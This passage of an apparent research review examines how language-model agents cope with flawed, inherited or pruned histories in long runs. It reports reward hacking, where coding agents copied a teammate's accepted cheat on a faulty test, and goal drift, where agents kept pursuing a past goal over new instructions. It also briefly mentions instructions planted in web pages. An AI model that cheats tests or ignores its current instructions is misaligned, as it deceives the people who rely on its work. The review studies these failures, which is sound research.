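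With the new method, a 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 47.7% on eight mathematics benchmarks, up from 39.4% with standard on-policy distillation. The method prepares the teacher and also lets it write short passages in the middle of the student's answers. An earlier method that lets an unprepared teacher write such passages reached 45.4%, so most of the improvement doesn't come from the preparation.

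### Runs longer than those in training

All of these methods train a model on its own prefixes, but only for the tasks and lengths used in training. There is some evidence that the benefit extends further. For the search model trained on its current mistakes, the training questions needed at most four passages. On a new set of questions that need three to five, it found all the needed passages among its first ten results 28% of the time, compared with 22% for the model trained on clean histories. Its success still fell quickly with length, from 57% for three passages to 7% for five, averaged over five training runs.

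Ma and colleagues also tested a method that cuts off the student's training answers at 4,096 tokens. In tests with a limit of 16,384 tokens, this student averaged 44.5%, better than a student trained by standard distillation on answers of up to 16,384 tokens. So training on only the beginning of an answer can be enough for the student to do well on the whole answer. But the typical answer was only 3,000 to 5,000 tokens long, far shorter than an agent's run over hundreds of steps.

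A student can also learn its teacher's reaction to errors. If the teacher becomes more likely to make a mistake after seeing one, a student that matches its probabilities perfectly will too. On-policy distillation can therefore reduce exposure bias without reducing self-conditioning. The expert in Ortega and colleagues' proposal avoids this problem because its choices don't depend on the learner's mistakes. Rewards for correct answers don't depend on a teacher's reactions, but the model receives them only in situations it encounters during training.

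A reliable model trained on its own outputs rarely trains on sequences with several mistakes. Suppose a model makes an error once in 1,000 steps on average, independently of earlier errors, and trains on runs of 50 steps. About 95% of its training runs contain no error, and only about one in 50,000 contains three or more. In use, a run of 5,000 steps would contain five errors on average, so for much of the run the model would be continuing from a history with several errors, which almost never occurred in training.

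## What happens when an agent's history is replaced or removed

A developer can change an agent's history instead of training the model to cope with a flawed one. The agent can continue from another model's work, or from its own work with earlier replies shortened or deleted. Experiments of this kind also test whether a model's own text affects it differently from other text in the same place.

Replacing a model's history with a better model's could help or hurt its performance. A model's own text is familiar to it, and reinforcement learning gives it practice in continuing such text. If that familiarity matters, the model should do worse with another model's history, even a better model's. But if the model treats its history as examples of how to do the task, good examples should help it and bad ones should hurt it, whoever wrote them.

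### Swapping models between tasks

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, tested agents on series of tasks in which later tasks depend on earlier results. In the shopping series, an agent buys six compatible products, one at a time, within a shared budget. In travel planning, it adds travellers to a group trip one at a time, and in web search, it answers simpler questions that build up to a hard one. After about a quarter, half or three quarters of a series, the researchers switched to a different model, which received the full record of the earlier work, including the reasoning. They scored the new model by the share of the remaining tasks it completed.

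On shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-27B scored 62.1% when it had done the earlier tasks itself, but only 28.7% when it took over from the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. The smaller model scored 12.9% after its own history and 47.5% after the larger model's. Unfamiliarity with another model's history can't explain this pattern, because it would have lowered both models' scores.

For each swap, Choi and colleagues compared how much the earlier model outscored the later one when each worked alone with how much the later model's score changed when it inherited the earlier model's history. Across 18 combinations of models and tasks, the correlation was 0.93. The published scores imply a slope of about 0.5, so an inherited history moved a model's score roughly halfway towards that of the model that wrote it.

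The correlation looks stronger than it should because both numbers are calculated by subtracting the later model's own score. They would be correlated even if every model ended up with the same score after a swap. Comparing the same model after different histories avoids this problem. In shopping, Qwen3.5-27B scored 62.1% after its own history and 60.0% after one by Gemma-4-31B, which is about as good at the task. In travel planning, where Gemma was much weaker, its history lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score from 51.8% to 29.7%. The quality of the earlier model mattered much more here than whether it was a different model.

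A weak model also leaves wrong purchases behind, which can make later tasks harder. Choi and colleagues therefore separately analyzed cases where both models had succeeded and failed at the same earlier tasks. The correlation was still 0.91, but the effects were smaller. Qwen3.5-27B's loss in shopping shrank from 33 to 15 points, and the small model's gain shrank from 35 to 24. The outcomes of earlier tasks thus explain only part of the change. The matching is also imperfect, since two models can fail the same task by buying different wrong products.

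A small set of physics problems was an exception. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 52.7% after the weak Qwen model's history and 44.9% after its own. With Qwen's history, it reached the output length limit in 6% of the later tasks instead of 15%, which probably accounts for much of the gain.

### Measuring a shift in behaviour

To see whether models also copy habits, Choi and colleagues measured features such as the length of search queries. Let $v_X$ and $v_Y$ be the averages for an earlier model $X$ and a later model $Y$ when each works from its own history, and let $v_{X\to Y}$ be the average for $Y$ after it inherits the history of $X$. The normalised shift is

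$$\pi_{X\to Y} = \frac{v_{X\to Y}-v_Y}{v_X-v_Y}.$$

A shift of 0 means that $Y$ behaves as usual, and a shift of 1 means that it behaves like $X$. Qwen3.5-4B's shopping queries had 3.82 words on average and Qwen3.5-27B's had 8.18. After the large model's history, the small model's queries grew to about 7.92 words, so the shift is

$$\frac{7.92-3.82}{8.18-3.82} = 0.94.$$

The shift in the other direction was 0.85, and the large model's queries shrank to about 4.5 words. The large model also mentioned the budget less often in its reasoning, nearly as rarely as the small model did.

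These features don't represent all behaviour, because a language model proposed them and the researchers mostly kept those on which the two Qwen models clearly differed. The shifts also don't prove that copied habits caused the changes in score. But imitation is the most natural explanation for the shift in query length, since a history with short queries contains no error that would force the next model to write short queries.

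### Inheriting another agent's goal

An inherited history can also affect which goal an agent pursues. In Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, agents manage a fund in a simulated stock market. Their instructions tell them to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urge them to invest in companies with low emissions. The researchers define drift at any step as

$$\mathrm{GD} = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{goal}}-B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}},$$

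where $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal and $B_{\text{other}}$ the money in stocks that work against it. An agent with 80% of its budget in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones has a drift of 0.2.

Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted from the goal under the pressure, but the newer models hardly drifted at all. Menon and colleagues then had each newer model continue for ten steps from a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking generally moved even further from the goal. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble getting back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to it consistently.

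Some of this drift comes from the inherited portfolio, because the score counts shares that the earlier agent bought. In a version where the goal changed partway through, most models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the old shares. The wording of the instructions also mattered, since GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when told explicitly that the budget included existing holdings. But old shares and unclear wording can't easily explain why Qwen3-235B and Gemini increased the drift after taking over.

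Menon and colleagues suspected that a model's own earlier messages might influence it especially strongly. To test this, they had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in its instructions to low emissions and left the rest of the history unchanged. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently kept pursuing profit. Claude with thinking usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models did so reliably.

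This shows that some models follow their own past behaviour over their current instructions, but not that they do so because the behaviour was their own. Showing that would require a comparison with an equally consistent history from another model. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking even followed GPT-4o-mini's drift in one test and readily abandoned its own earlier goal in the other, though the tests differed in more than who wrote the history.

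The effect also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where agents put patients in order, only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably after taking over from GPT-4o-mini under pressure. None of the models is newer than 2025, and each result comes from five or ten runs.

### Does it matter who wrote the history?

*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest comparison of histories written by different models. Nine models each wrote the early replies in a conversation, and each of the nine then wrote the last reply to every version. Averaged over all 72 pairs of different models, continuing from another model's replies instead of its own raised a model's success rate by 2 percentage points on a test of following instructions, and changed its score on questions about a passage by less than half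 a point. If models worked best from their own text, switching should usually have lowered their scores.

These averages combine very different results for individual models. GPT-5-nano gained 6 to 13 points on the instruction test when given any other model's history, while DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse on the passage questions. Khraishi and colleagues could explain about 70% of the variation by adding two numbers for each pair of models, the earlier model's influence and the later model's sensitivity. On the instruction test, some of the gain may come directly from the earlier model's work, because the score also reflects how well that model followed the first instructions.

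In all these experiments, the other model's text appeared where the later model's own replies would normally be, so it looked as if the later model had written it. A model may treat such text as its own. When one group of researchers replaced GPT-5.2's earlier replies with random passages, the model apologised in one case for having written irrelevant garbage.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that 94% of programming agents cheated on a faulty test after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Agents copied an identical cheat less often when it was presented as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84) than when it was presented as a teammate's (84 of 84).

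Most of this evidence fits the idea that history works as a set of examples. That idea explains why a strong model's history helps a weak model, why a weak model's history hurts a strong one, and why specific habits carry over in both directions. It also fits the earlier experiments in which researchers wrote the errors into the history themselves. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adds some evidence from inside the models, reporting strong attention to earlier responses in a pattern it associates with imitation. It describes agents as copying those responses as if they were worked examples.

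But a history also contains facts, and a better model usually records more useful ones, which could also explain the correlation in Choi and colleagues' experiments. Which model wrote the history also made some difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse on the instruction test after every other model's history than after its own. Its own replies may have been the best examples available, or they may have been easier for it to continue.

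### Removing a chatbot's earlier replies

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, asked whether a chatbot needs its earlier replies at all. They took real conversations and had four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, write the next reply with different parts of the history removed. GPT-5 then compared each result with a reply based on the full history:

| What the model could read | Quality compared with the full history |
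|---|---|
| User's messages and one-sentence summaries of the replies | Often better |
| Only the last exchange | Often about equal |
| Only the user's messages | Modestly worse |
| Only the current message | Much worse |

One reason is that people often change the subject or ask questions that make sense on their own. Huang and colleagues estimate that 36.4% of users' messages could be answered without any of the earlier conversation.

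Old replies can also cause errors, a problem the researchers call context pollution. In one conversation, a user asked for code to plot data with one method and later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting that was right only for the first. An automated check found problems of this kind in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2, or 14%. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the problem disappeared in all 96 cases they retested, so length alone wasn't the cause. This result should be expected, however, because a model can't carry over a setting that is no longer in its context.

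Despite the paper's title, its main experiments used replies from the original conversations, mostly written by other models. A separate test used the models' own replies. Removing those replies often made little difference to quality, so on average they were no more useful than the original ones.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested removal on automatically scored tasks, which a simulated user revealed piece by piece. The researchers later replaced each of the model's replies except the last with the word "Acknowledged". Over 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller sample, the gain was 0.069 with a single word and 0.068 when they repeated the word to match the length of the original reply.

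They then took 237 conversations with low scores and replaced one reply at a time, trying about six replacements per conversation. In 64% of the conversations, at least one replacement raised the score. Chance probably accounts for some of these improvements, because the scores started low and each conversation had several chances to improve. More than half of the individual replacements changed nothing.

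### Resetting a polluted context

If only some replies do harm, a program could look for them and intervene only when necessary. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), a different group's follow-up to Huang and colleagues' work, describes a method called AC3. A separate model, the analyser, first uses only the user's messages to describe what the user wants. It then checks the assistant's earlier work against that description. If it finds a problem, the most successful version of the method replaces the conversation with the description, a summary of the correct work, and the user's latest message.

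On 107 database tasks that a user revealed piece by piece, the assistant succeeded 56.1% of the time with its full history, 69.2% with only the user's messages and 75.7% after a reset. Ordinary summaries of the conversation didn't help, with success rates of 53.3% or lower. A faithful summary also preserves the assistant's mistaken assumptions. These results are consistent with the good results for summaries in Huang and colleagues' experiments, where many messages didn't depend on earlier replies and a judge rated the quality.

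The analyser was also vulnerable to the influence of the assistant's replies. In a version that only added the analysis to the conversation, the assistant solved 53% of a small set of difficult programming tasks. When the analyser could also read the assistant's replies while working out what the user wanted, the rate fell to 11%, below the 16% without any analysis. Telling the analyser to ignore the assistant's reasoning did not fully reverse the drop.

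AC3 is much better at discarding text than at finding the harmful parts. On tasks that a user revealed piece by piece, it found a problem in 94–99% of the turns it checked, so it nearly always intervened. In a test on 66 assistant-written passages, a reset kept only 5, none of them useful. Removing a single passage had an average effect close to zero, with a few passages doing most of the harm. A method that could identify those few might do better, but the gains so far come from restating the user's request without the assistant's interpretation.

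### What removal loses

In the experiments where removal works best, the user's messages contain the whole task. An agent that uses tools also needs a record of its actions and their results. In a customer-service simulation, three models given AC3's cautious form of reset solved 58–72% of phone problems, compared with 68–79% for the same models with their full history. When the researchers removed everything on the assistant's side, all three scored 0%. This also removed the results of diagnostic tests, so the agents repeated the tests until they ran out of steps. This is strong evidence that agents need their observations, but it doesn't show that they need their own words, because the experiment removed both.

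In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the agent's history from the results of its work. One coding agent started on a real software issue and another took over partway. The second agent always received the edited files, but in some runs it didn't receive the record of how the first had worked. The table shows the share of issues solved, averaged over seven handoff points.

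| First agent, then second | Second agent alone | With the full record | Record removed, files kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, then Opus 4.7 | 79.2% | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, then Sol | 83.7% | 67.5% | 79.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, then Haiku 4.5 | 54.6% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, then Luna | 63.6% | 81.0% | 75.4% |

Removing the other model's record helped the stronger models and hurt the weaker ones. Removal loses information even where it helps. Sol solved more issues without Luna's record, but its runs averaged 25 steps instead of 17 and cost more. A stronger model can apparently find the lost facts again. The edited files also affected the results, since Opus did best when it restarted from the original files. For the Claude pair, restarting also cost less than continuing with the full record, even counting the cost of Haiku's abandoned work.

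Choi and colleagues found the same reversal when they replaced the earlier model's history with a summary. These are the average scores over shopping, travel planning and web search:

| Earlier model, then later model | Later model's own history | Full inherited history | Summary of inherited history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, then Qwen3.5-27B | 43.3% | 23.7% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, then DeepSeek | 49.8% | 38.6% | 43.8% |
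| Qwen3.5-27B, then Qwen3.5-4B | 12.2% | 28.6% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek, then Qwen3.5-4B | 12.2% | 28.2% | 16.9% |

A summary removes examples of how the earlier model worked, along with some of the facts in its reasoning. The shopping results suggest that the examples matter. With a summary of Qwen3.5-27B's work, the small model went back to short search queries and scored 10.7%, slightly less than when it continued from its own history, even though most of the purchases it inherited were correct. But the summary may have left out useful details, such as how the products compared, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of losing examples from the effect of losing facts.

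Choi and colleagues turned the finding into a rule for agents that alternate between two models. Before the stronger model takes over, the program summarises only what the weaker one wrote and leaves the rest of the history unchanged. This scored higher than passing on the full history in all 16 combinations of models, tasks and starting order. It also scored higher than summarising both models' work in 11 of the 16, mostly by a small margin.

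## How much of an agent's unfamiliar input is of its own making

When one agent takes over from another, it inherits a record of the earlier work and the files changed during that work. Other files in the project may have been there for years. How developers should prepare an agent for unfamiliar input depends on where the input comes from. They can learn what their agent tends to write by running it before release, but they can't anticipate every request, tool or attack.

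### Three sources of input

An agent's own reasoning, messages and tool requests make up part of its context. Another part results from its actions, such as an error message after a faulty edit. The rest, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the project's original files, doesn't depend on the agent.

Suppose a user asks an agent to make a function return 0 for an empty list instead of crashing. The context might grow like this:

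| Item in the context | Source |
|---|---|
| General instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request | Independent |
| A short plan and a command to open the file | Written by the agent |
| The original contents of the file | Independent |
| An edit that checks whether "value" is empty, although the list is called "values" | Written by the agent |
| The edited lines, which the editing tool prints back | Caused by the agent |
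| A command to run the tests | Written by the agent |
| An error message that no variable "value" exists | Caused by the agent |
| A warning, in the same output, that the project uses an outdated library | Independent |

A single tool output can reflect both the original code and the agent's changes to it. A workable rule is to count an observation as caused by the agent to the extent that it reflects the agent's edits or mistakes. For example, if the agent runs the tests before changing anything, the output depends only on the original code.

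This rule ignores the agent's choice of what to read. After a wrong guess about a bug, an agent may open thirty irrelevant files. Other people wrote those files, but they appear together in the context only because of the agent's mistake.

### What fills the context

Observations usually take up the most space in a software agent's context. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, recorded 150 runs in which GPT-4.1-mini worked on real software issues using SWE-agent, a program that lets a model edit files and run commands. Excluding the initial prompt, observations made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn, and the model's reasoning and actions made up the other 16%. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, report that observations were also the largest part of the context when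 people used newer models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The balance between text an agent generates and text it receives depends on the agent and its environment. *SHERLOC* (2026) describes a bug-locating agent that reasons at length, averaging 19,500 tokens of reasoning and 9,000 of tool output per run. In *Coherence Collapse* (2026), GPT-5-mini received 1,497 tokens of shell output on one set of programming tasks and 21,460 on another.

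*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions of everyday use of Claude Code and Codex by 43 developers. At the median step, the model read about 119,000 tokens of earlier history and wrote 214. When the context grew between steps, it grew by an average of 1,719 tokens in Claude Code and 1,838 in Codex. The models wrote an average of 690 tokens per step in Claude Code and 415 in Codex. The models' own output therefore made up roughly 40% of the growth in Claude Code and 23% in Codex, or less if the program discarded some of the reasoning.

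These counts don't show how many of the observations the agent caused. *Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from agents that wrote fast programs for graphics chips. One agent followed a fixed script with no human involvement, and 82% of the text it read through its tools was its own program. For a second agent, which a person guided with short questions and instructions, the share was 26%. The 26% covers only code, but this agent also ran 937 benchmarks and 429 performance profiles, and much of their output described programs it had written.

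### Why runs of the same task differ

Repeated runs of one task show how much an agent's own choices affect what it reads. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on 500 software issues, using three models and two sets of tools. Two runs of the same task typically differed within the first 1% of their tokens. For DeepSWE-preview, a model specialised in such tasks, the median first difference was at token 5 at a temperature of 1 and token 56 at a temperature of 0. Runs differ even at 0 because rounding and the way servers group requests can change which token is most probable.

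In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to extend part of the web framework Django. The runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then the model wrote that it would "search for" the relevant code in one run and "check" the source in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file, later put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

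Where two runs first differ is a weak measure, because early differences are almost inevitable. If two runs choose the same token 90% of the time, about half of all pairs will differ by the seventh token. Many of these differences don't matter, but the success rates are better evidence that some do. With one set of tools, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five.

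All runs of a task begin with the same request and files, so their histories differ mainly because of the agent's own tokens, though chance events such as a slow tool also contribute. But histories can differ without being unfamiliar, as in the Django example, where both openings were ordinary.

### An argument with four premises

These findings suggest an argument that agents themselves produce most of the off-distribution input that makes long runs fail. Its premises are that

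- the agent writes or causes most of its input;
- this input is unlike its training data;
- the unfamiliarity causes the failures, rather than the length of the history or the bad example set by errors;
- other sources of unfamiliar input contribute less.

The argument could hold even if the agent didn't produce most of its input, because a small part of the context could contain nearly all of the unfamiliar text. If the agent does produce most of its input, though, its own mistakes and habits can have more effect.

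### Does the agent produce most of its input?

Suppose an agent writes 16% of its history and the other 84% is observations. The agent is then responsible for more than half of the history only if it caused at least about 40% of the observations. If it caused 82% of them, as Oliaro and colleagues measured for their scripted agent, its total share would be 85%. If it caused 26%, the figure for the other agent, its share would be 38%. These estimates combine figures from different agents, so they only indicate a possible range.

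The share of unfamiliar input that an agent creates itself probably rises during a run. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) found that agents mostly read and explore at first, and later turn to editing files and running commands. Early observations therefore come mainly from the original project, while later ones increasingly reflect the agent's changes.

Programs that shorten an agent's history also raise the share of it that the agent wrote. Lindenbauer and colleagues tested a method that hides observations more than ten turns old but keeps all of the agent's reasoning and actions. If every turn is 84% observation and 16% the agent's own words, this method leaves a visible history that is about 66% the agent's own words after 100 turns. Summaries can go further, because they replace even the user's messages and the original files with a model's account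 of them. In about 10% of the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, the context shrank in a way that indicated such a summary.

The claim is therefore plausible when an agent keeps returning to its own code over a long project, but doubtful when it mainly reads a large existing codebase.

### Is self-made input unlike the training data?

A model trained only on human-written text would have had few transcripts of agents at work in its training data. Developers now train on such transcripts deliberately. *SERA* (2026), a paper on coding agents, names synthetic generation and reinforcement learning as the two main ways to obtain them. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) added synthetic agent runs even to pretraining, where they made up 12% of 20 billion tokens.

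Reinforcement learning is the strongest reason to doubt that the input an agent creates for itself is unfamiliar. It trains the model on its own attempts, so similar attempts should be among the most familiar inputs in later use.

This familiarity extends only to the kinds of run that training produced, and may depend even on the sampling settings. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, a coding model trained with reinforcement learning, solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at 0. They attribute the gap to the benefits of random exploration. The gap may also arise because always choosing the most probable token, as the model does at a temperature of 0, leads to histories it seldom saw in training. Devstral-2, another coding model, did equally well at 0 and at its recommended temperature of 0.2.

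A model's own text can be unfamiliar to it, because familiarity depends on what the training data contained and not on how likely the model is to write the text. For example, the model gives repetitive loops a high probability, although people hardly ever write that way.

Text can also be improbable but familiar to a model. The version-control program Git labels each change to a project with a 40-character code, and each character can take 16 values. A model can only guess a new code, so it gives the right one a probability of about 1 in $10^{48}$. But text containing such codes is very common in coding models' training data.

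Familiarity has to be measured against the training data. Lauffer and colleagues came close to this by comparing their student models' histories with those of the expert whose runs the students were trained on. The students' histories drifted away from the expert's, while two random subsets of the expert's runs stayed close together, so the drift wasn't just noise. But they measured the whole history at each turn, so the result can't show whether the agent's words or its observations caused the drift.

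Lauffer and colleagues also trained a student on runs that the expert had taken over at different points. The student solved 31.0% of problems when the expert took over within the first seven turns, and 32.6% when it took over after turn 15. This is consistent with later histories being less familiar and therefore more useful for practice, but the difference is only eight problems.

### Observations the model never learns to predict

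Observations have an unusual place in training. In standard fine-tuning on agent runs, the model reads them but doesn't learn to predict them. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, tested what happens if it does. Let $A$ be the positions of the agent's tokens $y_i$ and $O$ those of the observations. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda = -\frac{\sum_{i \in A} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i}) + \lambda \sum_{i \in O} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{|A| + \lambda |O|}.$$

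Standard fine-tuning sets $\lambda$ to 0. Zhang and colleagues compared this with setting it to 1, training Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 50,000 terminal sessions generated by a stronger model. Observations made up about 45% of the tokens.

With $\lambda = 0$, the models became worse at predicting terminal output than they had been before fine-tuning. This seems to be because predicting actions and predicting terminal output soon require different changes to the network. At first, the parameter updates that would improve each had a cosine similarity of 0.83. After 10 to 20 training steps, the similarity was close to zero, so learning to act no longer helped the models predict the output.

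Observations are still in-distribution despite this, because the model has processed millions of them in training and learned which actions to take afterwards. But it does lose some of its ability to predict what a command will do.

### Does unfamiliarity cause the failures?

The same experiment is a rare test of whether a model that predicts observations poorly also completes fewer tasks. Right after fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 4.5% of terminal tasks if it had learned only actions and 4.4% if it had also learned observations. The larger model did slightly better with actions alone, at 9.2% against 7.9%. Worse prediction of observations therefore didn't lower success at this stage.

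A difference appeared only after reinforcement learning. The smaller model then solved 7.2% of tasks if it had learned to predict observations and 5.6% if it hadn't. For the larger model, learning to predict observations lowered success on a single attempt from 12.3% to 11.0% but raised the share of tasks solved at least once in 16 attempts from 23.6% to 27.0%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to the model still trying a wider range of actions. That explanation could hold even if the observations were familiar to the model.

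In most real failures, several explanations fit equally well. On a set of data-analysis tasks, Yuan and colleagues found that Gemma 4 with thinking switched off tried to edit files 2,757 times and failed 95.4% of the time. It often retried without recovering, and one run reached 786 turns. By then its history was very long, unlike almost anything in ordinary training data, and full of failures. With thinking switched on, the average run took 18 turns instead of 109.

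Length is especially hard to interpret because failure can make a run longer. In *TensorBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, Gemini 3.1 averaged 66 tool calls in successful runs and 115 in failed ones. Most of the other agents also made more calls in failed runs, though Claude 4.7 averaged 69 in both. An agent that hasn't found the answer keeps looking, and agents both take longer and fail more often on harder tasks.

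Self-written text can also do harm without being unfamiliar. The scripted agent that Oliaro and colleagues built kept notes in a file and read them in each new session. In one note, the agent wrote that a hardware limit made further progress on one configuration impossible. The note was ordinary text, but it was wrong, since an existing program, FlashAttention-3, didn't run into that limit. The agent still relied on it in later sessions. Its best program reached only about half the speed of FlashAttention-3, and the last 98 of 133 steps brought no real improvement. Oliaro and colleagues partly blame the conclusions inherited from earlier sessions.

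The experiments that separate these causes show that the content of a history can matter more than its novelty. In the running-sum task, more errors in the history lowered accuracy at a fixed length. In the model swaps, a history written by a better model often helped the agent, even though the agent hadn't written it. These results don't show that unfamiliarity is harmless.

### Other sources of unfamiliar input

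Changing an agent's tools can greatly change its success rate. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the software issues with one set of tools and 34.9% with the other. Unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the gap, because the researchers had written the more successful set themselves and no model had trained on it. In *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026), success rates stayed broadly similar across several interfaces with nearly the same capabilities. The tools' capabilities may therefore matter more than whether the model has seen them before.

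*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case in which unfamiliarity probably did matter. When a 30-billion-parameter model had only a command line, 22.5% of its runs on terminal tasks ended without any code, the highest rate in the study. The paper links this to the model's attempts to call tools that didn't exist in that interface. Blame is hard to assign here because the agent caused the failed calls but probably wouldn't have made them with the tools it was used to.

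Real users ask coding agents for more than the bug fixes that dominate many tests. In *SWE-chat* (2026), 18.2% of requests were for help understanding existing code, 12.1% were for new code and 12.1% were for debugging. Nearly a third fitted none of the specific categories. These figures show how varied requests are, but they don't measure how often an unusual request leads to failure.

An attacker may hide instructions in a web page that an agent is going to read, and a single sentence can be enough to change what the agent does. Because the attacker chooses the words for their effect, the share of input tokens that come from planted text is almost useless for estimating the harm it can do.

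Labels on failed runs offer another way to compare the sources of unfamiliar input. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs by five models as correct, neutral or wrong. Failures outside the agent's control, such as a dead web page, counted as neutral. In failed runs, 32–65% of steps were wrong and 4–10% were neutral, depending on the task set, so visible outside failures made up at most a tenth of the steps.

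Outside causes may have led to many of the wrong steps. An agent that misunderstands an unusual request gets the same label as one misled by its own earlier note. Every later step that depends on an error is also labeled wrong until the agent corrects it, which raises the share of steps labeled wrong. Lauffer and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the failures of their 32-billion-parameter student. Among failed runs in which the student never submitted a solution, GPT-5 attributed 58% to loops, 25% to errors in using tools and 17% to the context limit. These categories describe how the runs ended, not which input first misled the agent.

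These studies use different tasks and measures, so their results can't be combined into a ranking of sources. For example, a 29-point difference between two sets of tools can't be directly compared with a 58% share of loops.

### Measuring every source on one scale

The contribution of a source depends on how much unfamiliar text it supplies and how much harm that text does. If $u_k$ is the average amount of unfamiliar input from source $k$ in a run, and $b_k$ is the rise in the chance of failure per unit of it, a simple estimate of the contribution is

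$$c_k = u_k\, b_k.$$

Measuring $u_k$ properly requires access to the training data. A developer who has it could train a classifier to distinguish histories in the training data from those in real use, with equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a history a probability $q$ of coming from real use, then $q/(1-q)$ estimates how many times more common such histories are in use than in training. Replacing the text from one source at a time with familiar text would show how much of the novelty came from that source.

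Measuring $b_k$ requires an experiment. Researchers could save coding runs at points where all the work so far is correct and prepare eight versions of each. The versions would cover every combination of familiar and unfamiliar text from the three sources:

- To make the agent's own words unfamiliar, the researchers would rewrite its reasoning in an odd but accurate style and leave its commands alone.
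- To change the results of its actions, they would replace its earlier code with unusual code that behaves identically, and update the tool outputs to match.
- To change the independent input, they would rename the tools and rephrase the user's request without altering what either allows or requires.

The changes would have to add equal amounts of novelty, as measured by the classifier, and leave the length the same. The agent would then finish each task from the saved point. Other versions would add familiar text to vary the length, or ordinary mistakes to vary the number of errors. If odd but correct histories did little harm and ordinary mistakes did a lot, unfamiliarity would not be the main problem. Planted instructions would need a separate test, because their effect depends on what they tell the agent to do.

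The experiment would be large but feasible. According to Bjarnason and colleagues, detecting a 2-point difference on their 500 tasks takes about nine complete runs for each side of a comparison. With eight versions, every comparison can use all the data, with four versions on each side. Three runs per version would be enough, for a total of 24 runs or 12,000 attempts. This assumes that results from saved points vary about as much as results from full runs.

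The researchers should also record the agent's first action after each change, because it shows the direct effect of the unfamiliar input. The final result also reflects mistakes that the input caused, such as calls to missing tools, and everything that followed from them.

### What developers can sample before release

If an agent produces most of its harmful unfamiliar input itself, developers can find that input without guessing in advance what it will look like. They can run the agent on many realistic tasks, collect the histories in which it does badly, and train it to continue from them. If the harmful input comes mainly from outside, running the agent on the usual tasks won't reveal it. Developers would have to vary the tools, simulate difficult users, plant hostile text and monitor the agent in real use.

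Sampling finds common problems more reliably than rare ones. If a problem occurs in one run out of 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 test runs will miss it. In a million runs by users, it would occur about 100 times.

The unfamiliar input an agent creates for itself also depends on the task. An agent writes different code and makes different mistakes in a hospital's billing system than in a public test project. A developer who can't simulate the billing system can't sample the histories the agent would produce there.

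Run length is another limit. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, the median session had 15 model calls that followed a tool's result, and 90% of sessions had no more than 135. A test with 135 such calls would cover most sessions in full. But the longest 1% of sessions had at least 1,107 each, and together they accounted for at least 15% of all such calls. To sample what an agent writes that late in a session, a developer has to simulate more than a thousand steps of realistic work, along with the user's replies.
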